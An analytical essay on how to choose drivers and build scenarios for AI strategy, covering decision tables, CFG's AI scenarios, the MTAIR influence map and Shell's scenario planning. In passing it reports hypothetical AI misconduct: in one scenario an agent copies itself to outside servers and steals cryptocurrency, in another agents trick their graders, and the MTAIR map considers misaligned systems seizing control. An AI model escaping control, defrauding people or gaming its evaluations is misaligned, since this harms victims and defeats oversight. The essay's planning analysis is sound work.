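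The people who disagree most sharply about what one company should do alone are closer on coordination. In a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander says his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the companies most concerned about alignment. Amodei rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first. But he wants companies in democracies to coordinate their pace, and governments to seek an understanding with China.

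Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, suggests that one company could be the first to stop its capabilities research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume training if nobody followed. The pause would also reveal what rivals would do. Irving cautions, however, that the company would have to use ambiguous evidence about its rivals' intentions to decide whether to resume, and companies do not usually act on such evidence.

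### Strategic parameters

In AI governance, Matthijs Maas uses the term "strategic parameters" for features of the world that do much to determine which interventions are "appropriate, necessary, viable, or beneficial". He adds that different views about these features lead to different views about what to do. Corin Katzke's review for Convergence Analysis adopts the term and gives as common examples how long it will be until AI transforms society, how capabilities will grow after that, and how difficult alignment is.

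The right choice of parameters depends on the decision. Hua and Belfield asked whether the European Union could still enforce its competition law as AI advanced. They chose parameters relevant to enforcement, such as the number of companies or states with comparable AI and whether they compete or cooperate. The parameters had 486 possible combinations, so Hua and Belfield tested the law against each parameter separately.

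That shortcut can mislead when parameters interact. In Katzke's example, human-level AI in 20 years may look better than human-level AI in five if we consider timing alone. But if alignment turned out to be easy, someone might reasonably prefer the earlier date because the benefits would come sooner.

Parameters also vary in how much policy can change them. No policy can alter how closely general intelligence is tied to the pursuit of goals, but international safety standards exist only if governments create them. Both can count as strategic parameters, but they need different treatment in a scenario set, because a parameter that the plan may change cannot serve as a column in an ordinary decision table.

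### Why the columns must not depend on the choice

A standard decision table has a row for each action, a column for each state of the world, and a cell for the consequence of each action in each state. Leonard Savage gave the method its classic theory in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). The planner gives each state a single probability, which is the same for every row. To find an action's expected value, the planner multiplies the value of each consequence by the probability of its state and adds the results. If one action does better than all the others in every state, the planner should choose it and can skip this calculation. This rule is called dominance.

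Dominance reasoning fails badly when the choice affects which state comes about. Suppose safety work lowers the payoff by 5, a good future is worth 100, and a catastrophe is worth 0. These payoffs and the probabilities below are invented.

| | Good future | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Do the safety work | 95 | −5 |
| Skip it | 100 | 0 |

Skipping the work looks better by 5 in both columns. The same reasoning would count against fire alarms, vaccines and any other precaution that costs something. The mistake is to treat the columns as if the work had no effect on them. Suppose it raises the chance of a good future from 0.6 to 0.9:

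- Do the work: 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × (−5) = 85
- Skip it: 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60

The work is worth its cost if it raises the chance of a good future by more than five percentage points.

The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey made this kind of calculation into a general theory in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). He weights each outcome by its probability given the act:

V(act) = Σ P(outcome | act) × V(outcome and act)

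Outcomes can then serve as columns, because each row has its own probabilities.

Critics of Jeffrey point out that one thing can be evidence for another without causing it. Suppose developers give the most thorough testing to systems that already look dangerous. Thorough testing will then correlate with accidents, and a planner who takes the probability of an accident given thorough testing straight from past records will conclude that testing does harm. Causal decision theorists, such as Allan Gibbard and William Harper, therefore ask how likely an outcome would be if the planner performed the act. Jeffrey's defenders reply that the misleading correlation disappears if the planner knows how dangerous each system looked and accounts for it. On either view, the planner has to understand why testing and accidents are correlated.

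The example also fits Savage's theory if its columns describe how hard alignment is, which the planner cannot change, rather than outcomes.

| | Goes well either way (0.6) | Goes well only with the work (0.3) | Goes badly either way (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the safety work | 95 | 95 | −5 |
| Skip it | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The expected values are again 85 and 60, but skipping the work is no longer better in every column. The work lowers the value by 5 if alignment is easy or hopeless, and raises it by 95 in the case between. This assumes that safety work never turns a good future into a bad one. If it could, perhaps by giving developers false confidence, the table would need a fourth column.

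Forecasts of outcomes can mislead a planner in much the same way. Sarma and colleagues observe that knowing an event has a 20% chance of happening does little to help a decision-maker judge whether a given action would change that chance. They want forecasters to answer conditional questions instead, such as how different investment or diplomatic policies would shift the arrival of advanced AI. Forecasts can also change what happens. Moore's law began as an observation about computer chips and became a target that the industry planned around.

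Amodei applies the point to AI risk as a whole. He argues that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do, so he thinks it is fundamentally wrong to picture building AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed probability of disaster. This argument is sound, but his case for building AI at Anthropic also depends on the claim that the company's presence lowers the total risk, by showing competitors that careful practices are possible and giving them reasons to copy them. He concedes that staying ahead also speeds up the whole field. Which effect is larger depends on how competitors respond, so their responses belong in the columns of Anthropic's table.

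### Anthropic's three cases

The three columns for alignment difficulty closely match the optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios in Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023. In the optimistic case, the techniques available then are largely sufficient. In the intermediate case, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a large scientific effort could prevent it. In the pessimistic case, nobody can make very advanced AI safe, so nobody should build it.

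Better safety techniques and better ways of measuring safety were useful in all three cases, so Anthropic could begin work on both without knowing which case was true. Convergence Analysis quotes the company's reasoning for the intermediate case, in which the techniques might avert a catastrophe and the measurements would be essential for keeping the risk low.

Varying a single driver made that argument easy to follow, but it also meant that the set has no scenario in which competitors see the evidence and carry on. This matters in the pessimistic case, where the measurements help only if they persuade other developers to stop. The set also could not help the company decide how fast to go while it was still finding out which case it was in.

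Those questions dominate the company's more recent statements. The argument of Amodei's September essay depends on how fast AI is improving AI, and that of his November essay on how competitors and governments will behave. He called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He mentions the pessimistic case only in a parenthesis. Amodei believes that safe AI is possible and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Anthropic's strategy therefore still depends on how difficult alignment is, and on how reliably the company could recognise the pessimistic case while earning money from the models in question.

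### What it is worth to learn a driver

A planner who does not know a driver's value can investigate it, and a decision table shows how much the answer would be worth. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 0.6 probability that current training methods will suffice. The funder can spend the whole budget on improving them (Plan A) or spend part of it on looking for new methods (Plan B). The payoffs are again invented.

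| | Current methods suffice (0.6) | They do not (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 100 | 20 | 68 |
| Plan B | 80 | 60 | 72 |

Without further information, the funder should choose plan B. If the funder could first learn whether current methods suffice, it would choose plan A when they do, for a value of 100, and plan B when they do not, for a value of 60. The expected value would then be 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 60 = 84, so the information is worth 84 − 72 = 12. This is also plan B's expected regret, the average amount by which it falls short of the best plan in each case.

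The information has value because it might change the decision. Plans A and B are equally good when the probability that current methods suffice is two thirds, so a funder who starts at 0.6 is nearly indifferent between them. For a funder who starts at 0.95, plan A is clearly better and knowing the answer is worth only 2.

Research rarely gives a definite answer. Suppose the funder can pay for a study that is right 80% of the time, whichever answer is true. The funder would choose plan A after a favourable result and plan B after an unfavourable one. The expected value rises to 78.4, so the study is worth 6.4, about half as much as one that is always right. A study that is right 60% of the time is worth only 0.8, and one that is right less than about 57% of the time is worth nothing, because even a favourable result would not justify switching to plan A. A perfect answer is also worth nothing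 for this decision if it arrives after the funder has committed the budget.

These calculations suggest a way to judge safety research. The August experiment would be very valuable to a funder if it could distinguish a world where current methods suffice from one where they fail on highly capable systems. Benchmarks for known failures probably can't do this well, since scores might improve in both worlds. A study of how a safety technique holds up as models grow could be more valuable, even if it improved no model.

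### Policies that depend on timelines

Sarma and colleagues sort policies by how much they depend on a single driver, the time left until transformative AI. They recommend some investments whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, or by a route quite different from current methods. For governments, these include technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, and forums for international coordination. For laboratories they include safety research, and for funders better ways of measuring capabilities. Other policies depend on how much time is left. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if there is little, and waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense only if there is plenty. Decision-makers who adopt such a policy should state their assumption about timing and reconsider it as evidence comes in.

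The sorting is partly a response to the familiar argument that everyone should plan for short timelines because being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too early. Sarma and colleagues give this argument some weight. If transformative AI takes until 2050, a government that started in the 2020s will have trained its experts early, which does little harm. But early regulation can also entrench large companies and discourage research without anyone knowing what was lost, and people can justify almost any amount of spending by pointing to a possible catastrophe.

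They also match different policies to different kinds of evidence. On security, governments should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines and act as soon as a model demonstrates a dangerous ability, since a model that can help design a pathogen is worrying even before anyone sells access to it. Support for research should continue whatever the forecasts. Help for workers can wait for visible effects on jobs and wages, provided governments have already built the systems to deliver it.

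Sarma and colleagues ask what better forecasts would add if so many policies are worthwhile anyway. They answer that forecasts help decision-makers know what to watch and when to revisit the policies that depend on timelines. The table for plans A and B supports this, except that information about a driver has no value for a particular choice if one policy is best at every value of the driver. There can still be reason to learn more when a policy is robust but not always the best. Plan B, for example, does reasonably well in both columns, yet knowing which column applies is still worth 12.

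The authors acknowledge that robustness to timelines also has limits. Some leaders of AI laboratories expected human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, which is too soon for many of the recommended preparations to be ready. An evaluation institute that takes five years to build would not help if a dangerous system arrived in two. A joint pause has the same problem, because work on verification may have to begin years before anyone needs it. A funder who expects very short timelines might therefore do better to support agreements that use existing methods, such as placing outside evaluators inside companies.

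A policy can also work well across timelines but depend heavily on another driver. Safety research is on the list of robust investments, but a laboratory has to choose which research to do. More time helps if its current methods can be made safe for highly capable systems, but if they cannot, ten years of improving them will achieve little more than two. A scenario set that varied only the timeline would not show this, so a planner choosing between plans A and B needs a set that also varies alignment difficulty.

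## Choosing drivers and putting them in causal order

No scenario set can vary everything, and a diplomat working on a treaty needs different scenarios from a funder choosing between two plans. A planner can narrow a long list of factors to a few useful drivers in four steps: list the candidates, diagram how they affect one another, sort them for a named actor, and keep the ones that would change the actor's decision.

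### From a long list to a few drivers

Suppose a university group has to choose between a two-year project to improve current training methods and a six-year project to find new ones. Its members list everything that might affect how the choice turns out, including a treaty limiting the training of powerful AI, US-China rivalry, technology for checking that countries keep to a treaty, the pace of automation in AI research, alignment difficulty, job losses and loss of control.

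They then apply the test for causation to each pair and draw an arrow wherever one factor affects the other. Governments are more likely to sign a treaty if they can detect cheating, so an arrow runs from verification technology to the treaty. A treaty would slow automation and leave more time for research. The time available, the difficulty of alignment and the choice of project all affect whether anyone finds a reliable alignment method in time, which affects the chance of losing control.

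The sorting depends on who is planning.

| Factor | Government negotiating a treaty | University research group |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals' willingness to sign | Driver | Driver |
| Treaty limiting AI training | Lever | Driver |
| Alignment difficulty | Driver | Driver |
| The group's choice of project | Driver | Lever |
| A reliable alignment method | Outcome | Outcome |
| Loss of control | Outcome | Outcome |

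The treaty is a lever for the government because it can propose terms, sign, and pay for inspections. The research group can do none of this and has to pick a project without knowing whether there will be a treaty. But the government can't bring about a treaty alone, since others must also sign. Its decision table should therefore have a row for each offer it could make and a column for each way its rivals might respond. The table shouldn't have a column headed "treaty signed", because that outcome depends partly on which offer the government makes.

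To decide which drivers to keep, the group changes one at a time and checks whether that changes which project is better. Suppose it expects AI to outgrow current methods in eight years with a treaty and in three years without one. The six-year project makes sense only with a treaty, so the treaty stays on the list. The group drops job losses because they don't affect which project is better, even though they might matter enormously to the world.

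The group can also drop verification technology, because it affects the group's choice only through the treaty. Once a scenario specifies whether there is a treaty, the group gains nothing from knowing how good the inspectors' equipment is. Rivalry is harder to drop because it makes a treaty less likely but may also speed up automation directly, so a scenario that specifies only the treaty would miss part of rivalry's effect. The government would keep both drivers, since they affect whether a treaty is worth pursuing.

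### The Centre for Future Generations' nine parameters

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, used a similar process between August 2024 and April 2025 to write AI scenarios for policymakers. It published its definitions, reasons and rules with the scenarios so that others can check them.

The team began with 25 parameters by its own count, although its published lists contain 22. It chose them for decision relevance, meaning that changing one would alter a major decision, such as where to invest billions or what to put in an international agreement. It then cut the list to nine with a filter it calls "causal independence". Each parameter had to be not too far up or down the causal chain, and as independent of the others as possible.

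The core set leaves out ten parameters that are upstream, meaning they mainly affect the future through the core ones. For example, a shortage of good training data could stop developers from automating AI research, and poor security at AI companies could let thieves leak a model or help China catch up. Other upstream parameters include a global recession, a public backlash and a Chinese move against Taiwan.

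CFG dropped rapid adoption of AI, job loss, and AI that can undermine nuclear deterrence from its list of drivers because they follow largely from the core ones. CFG thought job loss depended mostly on how autonomous AI becomes, whereas the British government's scenarios for 2030 separate job loss from adoption.

Most of this sorting is sensible, but "upstream" needs a reference point. CFG puts a sudden take-off upstream because it makes misalignment more likely. It defines the take-off as going from half-automated AI research to superintelligence in less than a month, which can happen only once research is half automated. The take-off therefore comes after one core parameter and before another, which a diagram could show but two lists cannot.

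The nine that remained are all yes-or-no questions. The right-hand column below turns the reasons CFG gives for its choices into arrows.

| Parameter | "Yes" means | Other core parameters it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Useful agents | AI reliably does tasks of more than five steps from ordinary jobs | None given |
| Automated AI research | AI can make the whole research process at least three times faster | Rivalry |
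| Guardrails | Safeguards on closed models and biological design tools prevent large-scale misuse | Rivalry, treaty |
| Scalable alignment | Someone knows a method that keeps AI aligned even when people can no longer judge its work | None given |
| Narrow US lead | The best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one | Rivalry, treaty |
| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors | Scalable alignment |
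| Open-weight models | Anyone can download a model trained with more than 10²⁷ operations | Clear front-runner |
| US–China rivalry | Both governments have big projects to win a decisive advantage through AI | Guardrails, scalable alignment |
| Treaty | At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, EU and China, agree binding limits on AI development | Automated AI research |

Nine yes-or-no questions have 2⁹ = 512 combinations of answers. The team discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, mostly by looking at pairs and triplets of answers, and grouped the rest into ten narratives. Twenty outside experts, none of them from industry, then commented on drafts, and some of their comments changed the set. For instance, the team had assumed an arms race would end in open conflict, but added a second ending after experts described a long, wary stand-off.

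The result, CFG's *The future of AI*, has five scenarios with two endings each. In Plateau, AI hits technical limits. In Big AI, a few American companies dominate. In Diplomacy, governments cooperate after an accident. In Arms race, the United States and China compete for military advantage, and in Take-off, AI improves itself faster and faster. The names describe different things, including technical progress, market control and relations between governments, so the scenarios overlap. Take-off, for example, also includes a race between the United States and China, in which both governments back national champions and put the race ahead of safety.

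### Are the nine parameters independent?

They are not, by the project's own reasoning. The table contains ten arrows, some of which form loops. For example, rivalry can lead developers to cut corners on safety. This weakens guardrails, and the resulting misuse can affect the rivalry.

Rivalry and the treaty also affect each other, although the stated reasons do not link them directly. Governments hoping for a decisive advantage have little reason to accept limits, and a treaty that held would remove much of the point of their projects. In the Arms race scenario, China proposes a pause on military AI in 2028, and the United States refuses because it could not verify one.

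The method does not require drivers to be causally independent. A planner can combine two yes-or-no questions as long as all four pairs of answers are possible. Rivals do sometimes sign arms treaties, so a future with both rivalry and a treaty belongs in the set. Causal links start to matter when someone assigns probabilities. Suppose rivalry has a 50% chance, and a treaty has a 10% chance with rivalry and a 50% chance without it. The treaty's overall chance is then 30%. Treating the two as independent would give a 15% chance of both (50% × 30%), but the true chance is 5% (50% × 10%).

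The links also matter when a planner can change one of the parameters. For example, easing the rivalry would make a treaty more likely, so a government that considered the two separately would undervalue its efforts to ease the rivalry.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 22 experts, finds that most current AI risk models have the same weakness. They assume their parameters are independent, usually without justification. An AI model that is good at writing malicious software, for example, is probably also good at hiding it. With n parameters there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs to consider, so five parameters give 10 pairs and nine give 36. Jackson and colleagues treat this as a strong practical argument for using few parameters.

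Drawing arrows into "treaty" would also have meant asking what makes a treaty possible, which would have brought up factors that the lists leave out. In Diplomacy, an AI agent called Nova copies itself to outside servers and gathers about $140,000, mostly through scams and theft from cryptocurrency wallets. The scandal pushes governments into talks. In Arms race, no such accident happens, and the proposed pause fails for lack of verification. Much of the difference between these two futures therefore comes from a public accident and from what governments can verify, but neither is among the 22 listed parameters.

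### What the exclusion rules remove

CFG published four rules for discarding combinations, which together leave 210 of the 512. Half of the original combinations had no automated AI research, compared with a fifth (42) of those that remain. The rules therefore tilt the set toward scenarios with automated AI research, though these figures are counts of combinations, not probabilities.

The team removed futures in which alignment is unsolved and AI research isn't automated, because AI would be less capable in them, making misalignment less dangerous. The danger may well be smaller, but removing these futures oddly means that in every remaining slow-progress future, someone has found a method that keeps even superhuman AI aligned.

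The rule removes futures with a successful pause, in which governments sign a treaty because nobody has solved alignment, and the treaty stops developers before they automate research. People who campaign for a pause are aiming for this outcome, and a funder deciding whether to support them needs to see what happens next. The rule also removes futures in which slow progress gives researchers time for long projects, so the university group would never see the case in which its six-year project would be most useful. It also removes futures in which useful but unreliable agents are widespread and could do harm without speeding up research.

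The published Plateau scenario reintroduces some of this. Its agents learn to trick the software that grades their work, and nobody finds a general fix.

CFG calls rivalry without automated research unrealistic, arguing that AI would not become a national security priority without the rapid gains that automated research brings. But in its own Arms race scenario, an American model discovers previously unknown flaws in widely used software in the second half of 2026, and both governments respond with national projects. Large numbers of AI agents dramatically speed up research only a year or so later.

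The scenario does not strictly break the rule, because both answers are "yes" by the end. But a yes-or-no answer doesn't record which event came first. A government that expected automated research to come first might put off work on verification until the race had already started. The rule also excludes races that governments enter because they believe AI will be decisive, even if automated research never takes off. Those governments could still neglect safety or fight over Taiwan.

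An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and modify. The team says it left out futures with powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse because it considered misuse more relevant to policy and wanted to keep the set manageable, not because it thought those futures unlikely. However, the combination it lists for removal is open-weight models with *inadequate* guardrails. Taken literally, this rule removes the futures with misuse and keeps the ones without it. Either version leaves 210 combinations, so checking the total would not have revealed the mistake.

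The error is probably in the write-up rather than the selection, because in one ending of Plateau criminals use an open-weight model after researchers break its safeguards. But reversing the guardrails answer would not completely fix the rule, because the definition of guardrails covers closed models and biological design tools, and safeguards on a closed model don't stop someone from misusing a model they have downloaded.

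The intended rule also has a drawback, because a government considering a ban on open-weight models would see only futures in which the ban prevents harm, and none in which it mainly takes away cheap, useful tools. The finished stories are more balanced. In one ending of Big AI, for example, slightly inferior open agents give users an alternative to the dominant American companies.

**The US lead rule** removes futures that have a clear front-runner and a narrow US lead but no treaty. The table of parameters defines a narrow lead as less than one year, but the explanation of the rule defines it as at least one year. The rule makes sense only with the table's definition, since an American company that is a year ahead of everyone is also a year ahead of China. The exception for treaties also makes sense with that definition, because an international consortium could be the front-runner while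 American and Chinese companies stay level. With the other definition, the rule would remove an ordinary future in which one American company leads the world.

Even in the sensible version, the rule would also delete a future in which a Chinese developer is a year ahead of everyone, because the best American developer would still be "less than 1 year ahead". A question with three answers would work better: the United States is at least a year ahead, China is, or neither is.

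The five stories are still useful. The team revised them by judgement after applying the rules, and in several places the stories are better than the rules. The stories and their stated assumptions show which futures the set covers more reliably than the list of exclusions does.

### How far upstream to go

Every driver has causes of its own, so a planner has to decide where along the chain to stop.

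There are many distant causes. According to CFG, a shortage of data, a shortage of chips or a global recession could each hold back automated research. Replacing the single question about automation with one about each of these would raise the number of combinations from 512 to 2,048. The planner would also need to know how the three combine, for instance whether plentiful chips can make up for scarce data. A decision-maker would also learn little from a scenario about chip packaging until someone had worked out what it meant for AI.

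Leaving out upstream causes also has a drawback, because two drivers may share the same cause. Poor security could both release a powerful model to the public and shrink the American lead, so those two answers would tend to change together. Upstream causes also make a story believable. The data shortage reappears as an assumption of Plateau, and the public backlash as an assumption of Diplomacy.

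Near causes have the opposite problem of overlapping with outcomes. CFG counts guardrails as adequate if they prevent misuse that kills more than a million people, does more than $100 billion of damage or shifts election results by more than 3%. This parameter therefore includes the harm itself, so nobody could be sure that the guardrails had failed until the harm occurred. "Scalable alignment" is also close to an outcome. A laboratory's research is supposed to produce it, so it cannot be a column in the laboratory's decision table.

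A reasonable rule is to follow each chain towards the outcome and stop at the last factor that the plan does not affect. For the laboratory, that factor is alignment difficulty rather than a working alignment method. A European official who cannot influence American companies can reasonably stop at automated research. An American regulator who could slow those companies down would have to stop earlier, at the technical and economic conditions that determine how much slowing them would achieve. The rule keeps the driver as close to the decision as possible without building the plan's success into the scenarios.

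### Influence diagrams

Since the mid-1970s, decision analysts have had a standard way to draw such chains, the influence diagram. It usually shows choices as rectangles, uncertain factors as ovals and the result the planner cares about as a third shape, with arrows showing which items influence which. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016), which used these diagrams to study ways of reducing AI risk, describes them as Bayesian networks with decisions added. A Bayesian network gives the probability of each variable for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. The uncertain factors in an influence diagram correspond to drivers or outcomes, and the decisions correspond to levers.

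In 2021 and 2022, a team that included David Manheim, Daniel Eth and Aryeh Englander made an ambitious map of this kind for the Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project. The map built on a 2019 diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah of the main disagreements about AI risk. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), the summary report, describes software that could also hold probabilities. Convergence Analysis counts 26 main parameters in the map, each with its own smaller ones.

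The map starts with factors such as progress in hardware and competition to build highly capable AI. These lead to questions about how such AI might arrive, how quickly it would improve, and whether systems would develop their own goals during training. Proposed lines of safety research also feed into these questions. The map ends with possible catastrophes in which a misaligned system or group of systems seizes control, or people lose it gradually. Developers can prevent the misalignment either by aligning a system in advance or by keeping it correctable and fixing problems as they appear.

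An arrow from one factor to another in MTAIR means that knowing about the first should change one's estimate of the second, even if the first does not cause the second. Human evolution, for instance, may hold clues to how fast AI will advance without affecting it. These arrows are fine for organising a debate, but a planner who wants to know what a lever would achieve has to pick out the causal ones. Otherwise the planner could repeat the mistake of concluding that thorough testing causes accidents.

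*Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* explains that asking experts when "high-level machine intelligence" will arrive is no help if they define the term differently or doubt that it is a valid concept. The team had planned to collect probabilities from experts, but found that it first had to establish what they meant by such terms. It therefore tried asking people to sort cards bearing the terms into groups and explain their choices. When it described the exercise, the team had tried it only internally and was still unsure whether the results would be informative.

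A thesis on automating this kind of work credits the project with showing that long, philosophical arguments about AI can become formal models. Its chapter *Context and Theoretical Foundations* also estimates that each model took experts 200 to 400 hours. Updating a model meant rebuilding most of it, and each could represent only one view of the world. The estimate is rough, and the thesis proposes a faster method, but the complaint about updating is serious in a field that changes every month.

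More fundamentally, Convergence Analysis doubts that a simple diagram can capture events that are both complex and unprecedented. It notes that safety engineers have moved away from chains of cause and effect towards theories of complex systems. A wrong arrow early in the diagram may make everything after it wrong, and there is no past transition to superhuman AI to check the diagram against.

Jackson and colleagues describe technical problems that support this objection. A standard Bayesian network can't contain loops, so it can't directly show rivalry speeding up automation while automation intensifies rivalry. Modellers can get around this by giving each factor a date, so that rivalry in 2027 affects automation in 2028, which affects rivalry in 2029. But each added date means more probabilities to estimate. A yes-or-no factor with five yes-or-no causes needs 32 probabilities, and one with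 ten needs 1,024. Most models also show a single moment, so they don't capture how attackers and defenders keep adapting to each other.

The best argument for drawing a causal map is that planners make causal assumptions anyway. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* makes this point about probabilities, which people use implicitly whenever they make decisions about AI. A map exposes the assumptions to criticism. It can also show whether two people disagree about a number, such as the date when superintelligence will arrive, or about how the world works, such as whether AI will be aligned by default. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) draws its attack scenarios as Bayesian networks partly to make its assumptions clear. Jackson and colleagues add that building a model can reveal gaps in the evidence before anyone enters any numbers.

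This reply supports using maps to find mistakes, but it gives much less support for the probabilities they produce. It also applies only to factors already on the map. When a factor is missing, as verification is from the CFG lists, people notice only by comparing the map with a detailed story or with someone else's map.

Jackson and colleagues recommend keeping several models with different assumptions, because the places where they diverge show which assumptions matter most. For drivers, this could mean drawing two maps of the same decision, one in which automated research sets off the rivalry, as in the exclusion rule, and one in which the rivalry comes first, as in the Arms race story. A government using the first map could wait for signs of automation before opening talks with its rival, while one using the second would want to start before either side had launched a national project.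 It is worth looking for evidence of which driver comes first, because the order affects when to begin talks.

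## Building scenarios from two main uncertainties: the Shell tradition

After mapping the drivers, a planner still has to decide which futures to write about. In intuitive logics, Shell's method, a team studies the forces at work, separates the outcomes those forces have already determined from the ones still uncertain, and writes causal stories about the uncertain ones. Wack added that the stories should change how managers think the world works, because otherwise managers will keep making decisions as they did before. Many consultants now use a shorter version built on a grid of two uncertainties, though Wack was disappointed by such a grid when he tried one in 1970.

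### How Shell's team ruled out plentiful oil

From 1965 Shell used a system that planned six years ahead on the assumption that existing trends would continue. Six years was too short for oil projects, so Shell asked a dozen of its largest companies and business sectors to look 15 years ahead. For Wack's team in France, the two large uncertainties were the supply of natural gas, the only fuel that could compete with oil, and whether the government would open up an oil market that favoured French companies. The team combined two possible outcomes for each uncertainty to produce four scenarios.

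They were little help, leading only to "obvious, simplistic, and conflicting strategic solutions". A first set of global scenarios in 1971 was also little help. One assumed that existing trends would continue, one that oil-producing countries would triple their taxes, one that economic growth would be weak, and one that demand would shift to coal and nuclear power. The set covered a wide range and each story was consistent, but Shell's top managers could not act on it. They regularly decided whether to risk $5 million or $50 million on exploring for oil, so Wack did not think they were bad at handling uncertainty. But for those decisions they had geological theory to reason with, and the scenarios gave them nothing comparable.

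The team therefore studied what each of the main actors wanted. Iran's reserves would start to shrink after about five years, so it would soon gain more from raising prices than from pumping more oil. Saudi Arabia had plenty of oil but could not usefully spend the income, and oil in the ground would hold its value better than money in the bank. When the team sorted the exporters by their reserves and their ability to spend, no country ranked high on both, so none had both the oil and the motive to keep up with demand. Meanwhile, demand was growing faster, as American gas production levelled off and Japan's oil consumption rose by some 20% a year. A sharp price rise, which had looked like one possibility among several, now looked almost inevitable, though its timing and governments' response remained uncertain.

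Wack's team presented two families of scenarios in September 1972. The A family began with a supply disruption in 1975, and its three stories differed in whether private companies, governments or nobody solved the resulting problems. The B family assumed that there would somehow be enough energy, as most of Shell's managers believed, and spelled out what that would require. In one B story, growth had to stay low for ten years, although a boom was already beginning and voters would not accept the unemployment. In another, producers and consumers made generous concessions to each other, which the team considered artificial.

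The team called the last B story the "three-miracles" scenario:

- **Exploration:** Shell's own staff gave each oil province a 30% chance of yielding the reserves that demand in 1985 would require, but all of them had to succeed. With just three provinces and independent luck, the chance would be under 3%.
- **Politics:** producing countries had to run down their reserves to suit their customers, then watch inflation eat away the proceeds.
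- **Luck:** there could be no war, accident or unexpected peak in demand, because no spare capacity would be left to deal with one.

This persuaded top management to adopt scenario planning, but over the following months no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on it. In 1973 the team made the disruption its standard case and replaced the B family with two "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption came five or fifteen years late. Shell needed about five years to bring a new facility into service and fifteen to pay it off. The team used the phantoms to measure how much Shell would regret preparing for a shock that took that long to arrive. The planners also told each part of the business what to expect. They warned exploration managers that they were about to lose most of their concessions, and refiners that theirs was about to become a low-growth industry.

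The oil embargo came that October and convinced the remaining doubters. The 1972 scenarios from Wack's team had been right about the underlying pressure but wrong about the date by about two years. The case shows how a team can rule out a popular future by listing what that future would require. It is weaker evidence that such judgements are usually right, because it is a single success described by the man who led the work. The management magazine strategy+business adds that most companies that write scenarios, including Shell, find it hard to base decisions on them.

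### The two-by-two grid

Writers disagree about who invented the grid. *The Current state of scenario development* (2007) credits Wack, and calls the grid the default technique among consultants. Schultz, Crews and Lum (2012) credit Ogilvy with inventing it and Peter Schwartz with popularising it. Wack's article fits the second account better, because he describes his own grid as a first step that his team had to move beyond.

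The procedure below follows Nova's *How to build foresight scenarios* (2006), except for the story-writing step, which comes from a guide by the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP).

1. Agree on the decision or issue.
2. List the social, economic, political and technological forces that bear on it.
3. Set aside the predetermined elements, then pick out the critical uncertainties from what is left.
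4. Reduce these to two axes with two ends each, and cross them to make four cells.
5. Write a story for each cell.
6. Choose signposts that would show which story is coming true.

The third step preserves Wack's central idea, but teams easily rush it. Burt and Wright complain in *Pre-determined elements in the business environment* that people pay little attention to such elements. Wack's team spent most of its effort on them. It also didn't give its 1972 scenarios equal standing, since it expected managers to believe the A family and to recognize most of the B family as unrealistic. A grid gives all four cells the same standing, even if one of them depends on several very unlikely events.

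The grid's popularity has a practical explanation. *Deepening Futures with System Structure* (2016) observes that two axes help people keep four scenarios in mind, whereas executives struggle to discuss sets of eight or sixteen. But even within Shell's school, *Rethinking the 2×2 scenario method* (Ramirez and Wilkinson, 2014) finds two distinct interpretations of the method, called "grid" and "frames" in its subtitle. For example, a team could treat the axes as scales and ask where the world now stands on each, or it could treat the cells as four ways of seeing the same situation, in which case measuring the axes would be irrelevant. People in the same workshop may interpret the method differently without noticing.

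### A grid for alignment

Suppose a foundation has money for several years of grants. It can support improvements to current training methods, research into new methods, or ways to verify a joint pause. Of the drivers it cannot control, two stand out: how fast AI speeds up AI research and how hard alignment is.

The ends of each axis need definitions that someone could later check. For example, AI progress is "slow" if each generation of models takes about a year to develop, and "fast" if it takes about two months. Alignment is "easy" if current methods keep working on much more capable systems, and "hard" if only new methods would work.

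| | Alignment is easy | Alignment is hard |
|---|---|---|
| **AI research is slow** | Improve current methods. Alignment gives little reason to pay for a pause. | Support long projects to find new methods, and train people to run them. |
| **AI research is fast** | Pay for tests and fixes that developers can apply within weeks. | Pay for verification and outside evaluators first. Long projects will finish too late without a slowdown. |

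The best grant depends on both drivers. If alignment is hard, a six-year search for new methods makes sense when research is slow, but when research is fast, the results will arrive 36 AI generations later. Fast research makes a pause urgent for alignment only if alignment is hard. A foundation that considered speed alone might spend heavily on verification when quick tests and fixes would have been enough.

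The time between generations is a natural signpost for which row applies. It is harder to observe which column applies, and if research is fast, any study meant to determine this has to produce results within months.

Wack's approach would change the grid in two ways. First, it would treat as settled that AI is already speeding up the development of its successors, as Amodei said in September 2026. A story in which AI contributes nothing to that development therefore belongs with Shell's B family, and the slow row has to describe a speed-up that levels off.

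The team could also take the future its audience likes best and list what it requires. At an AI company this may be the fast and easy cell, in which the company builds at full speed and everything goes well. That would require current methods to keep working through dozens of generations, a few weeks of testing to catch any failures, and competitors to be just as careful. Shell could dismiss its three miracles because it had figures for reserves and demand. Nobody has such figures for alignment, so managers can use the exercise to see what they are relying on, but not to rule that future out.

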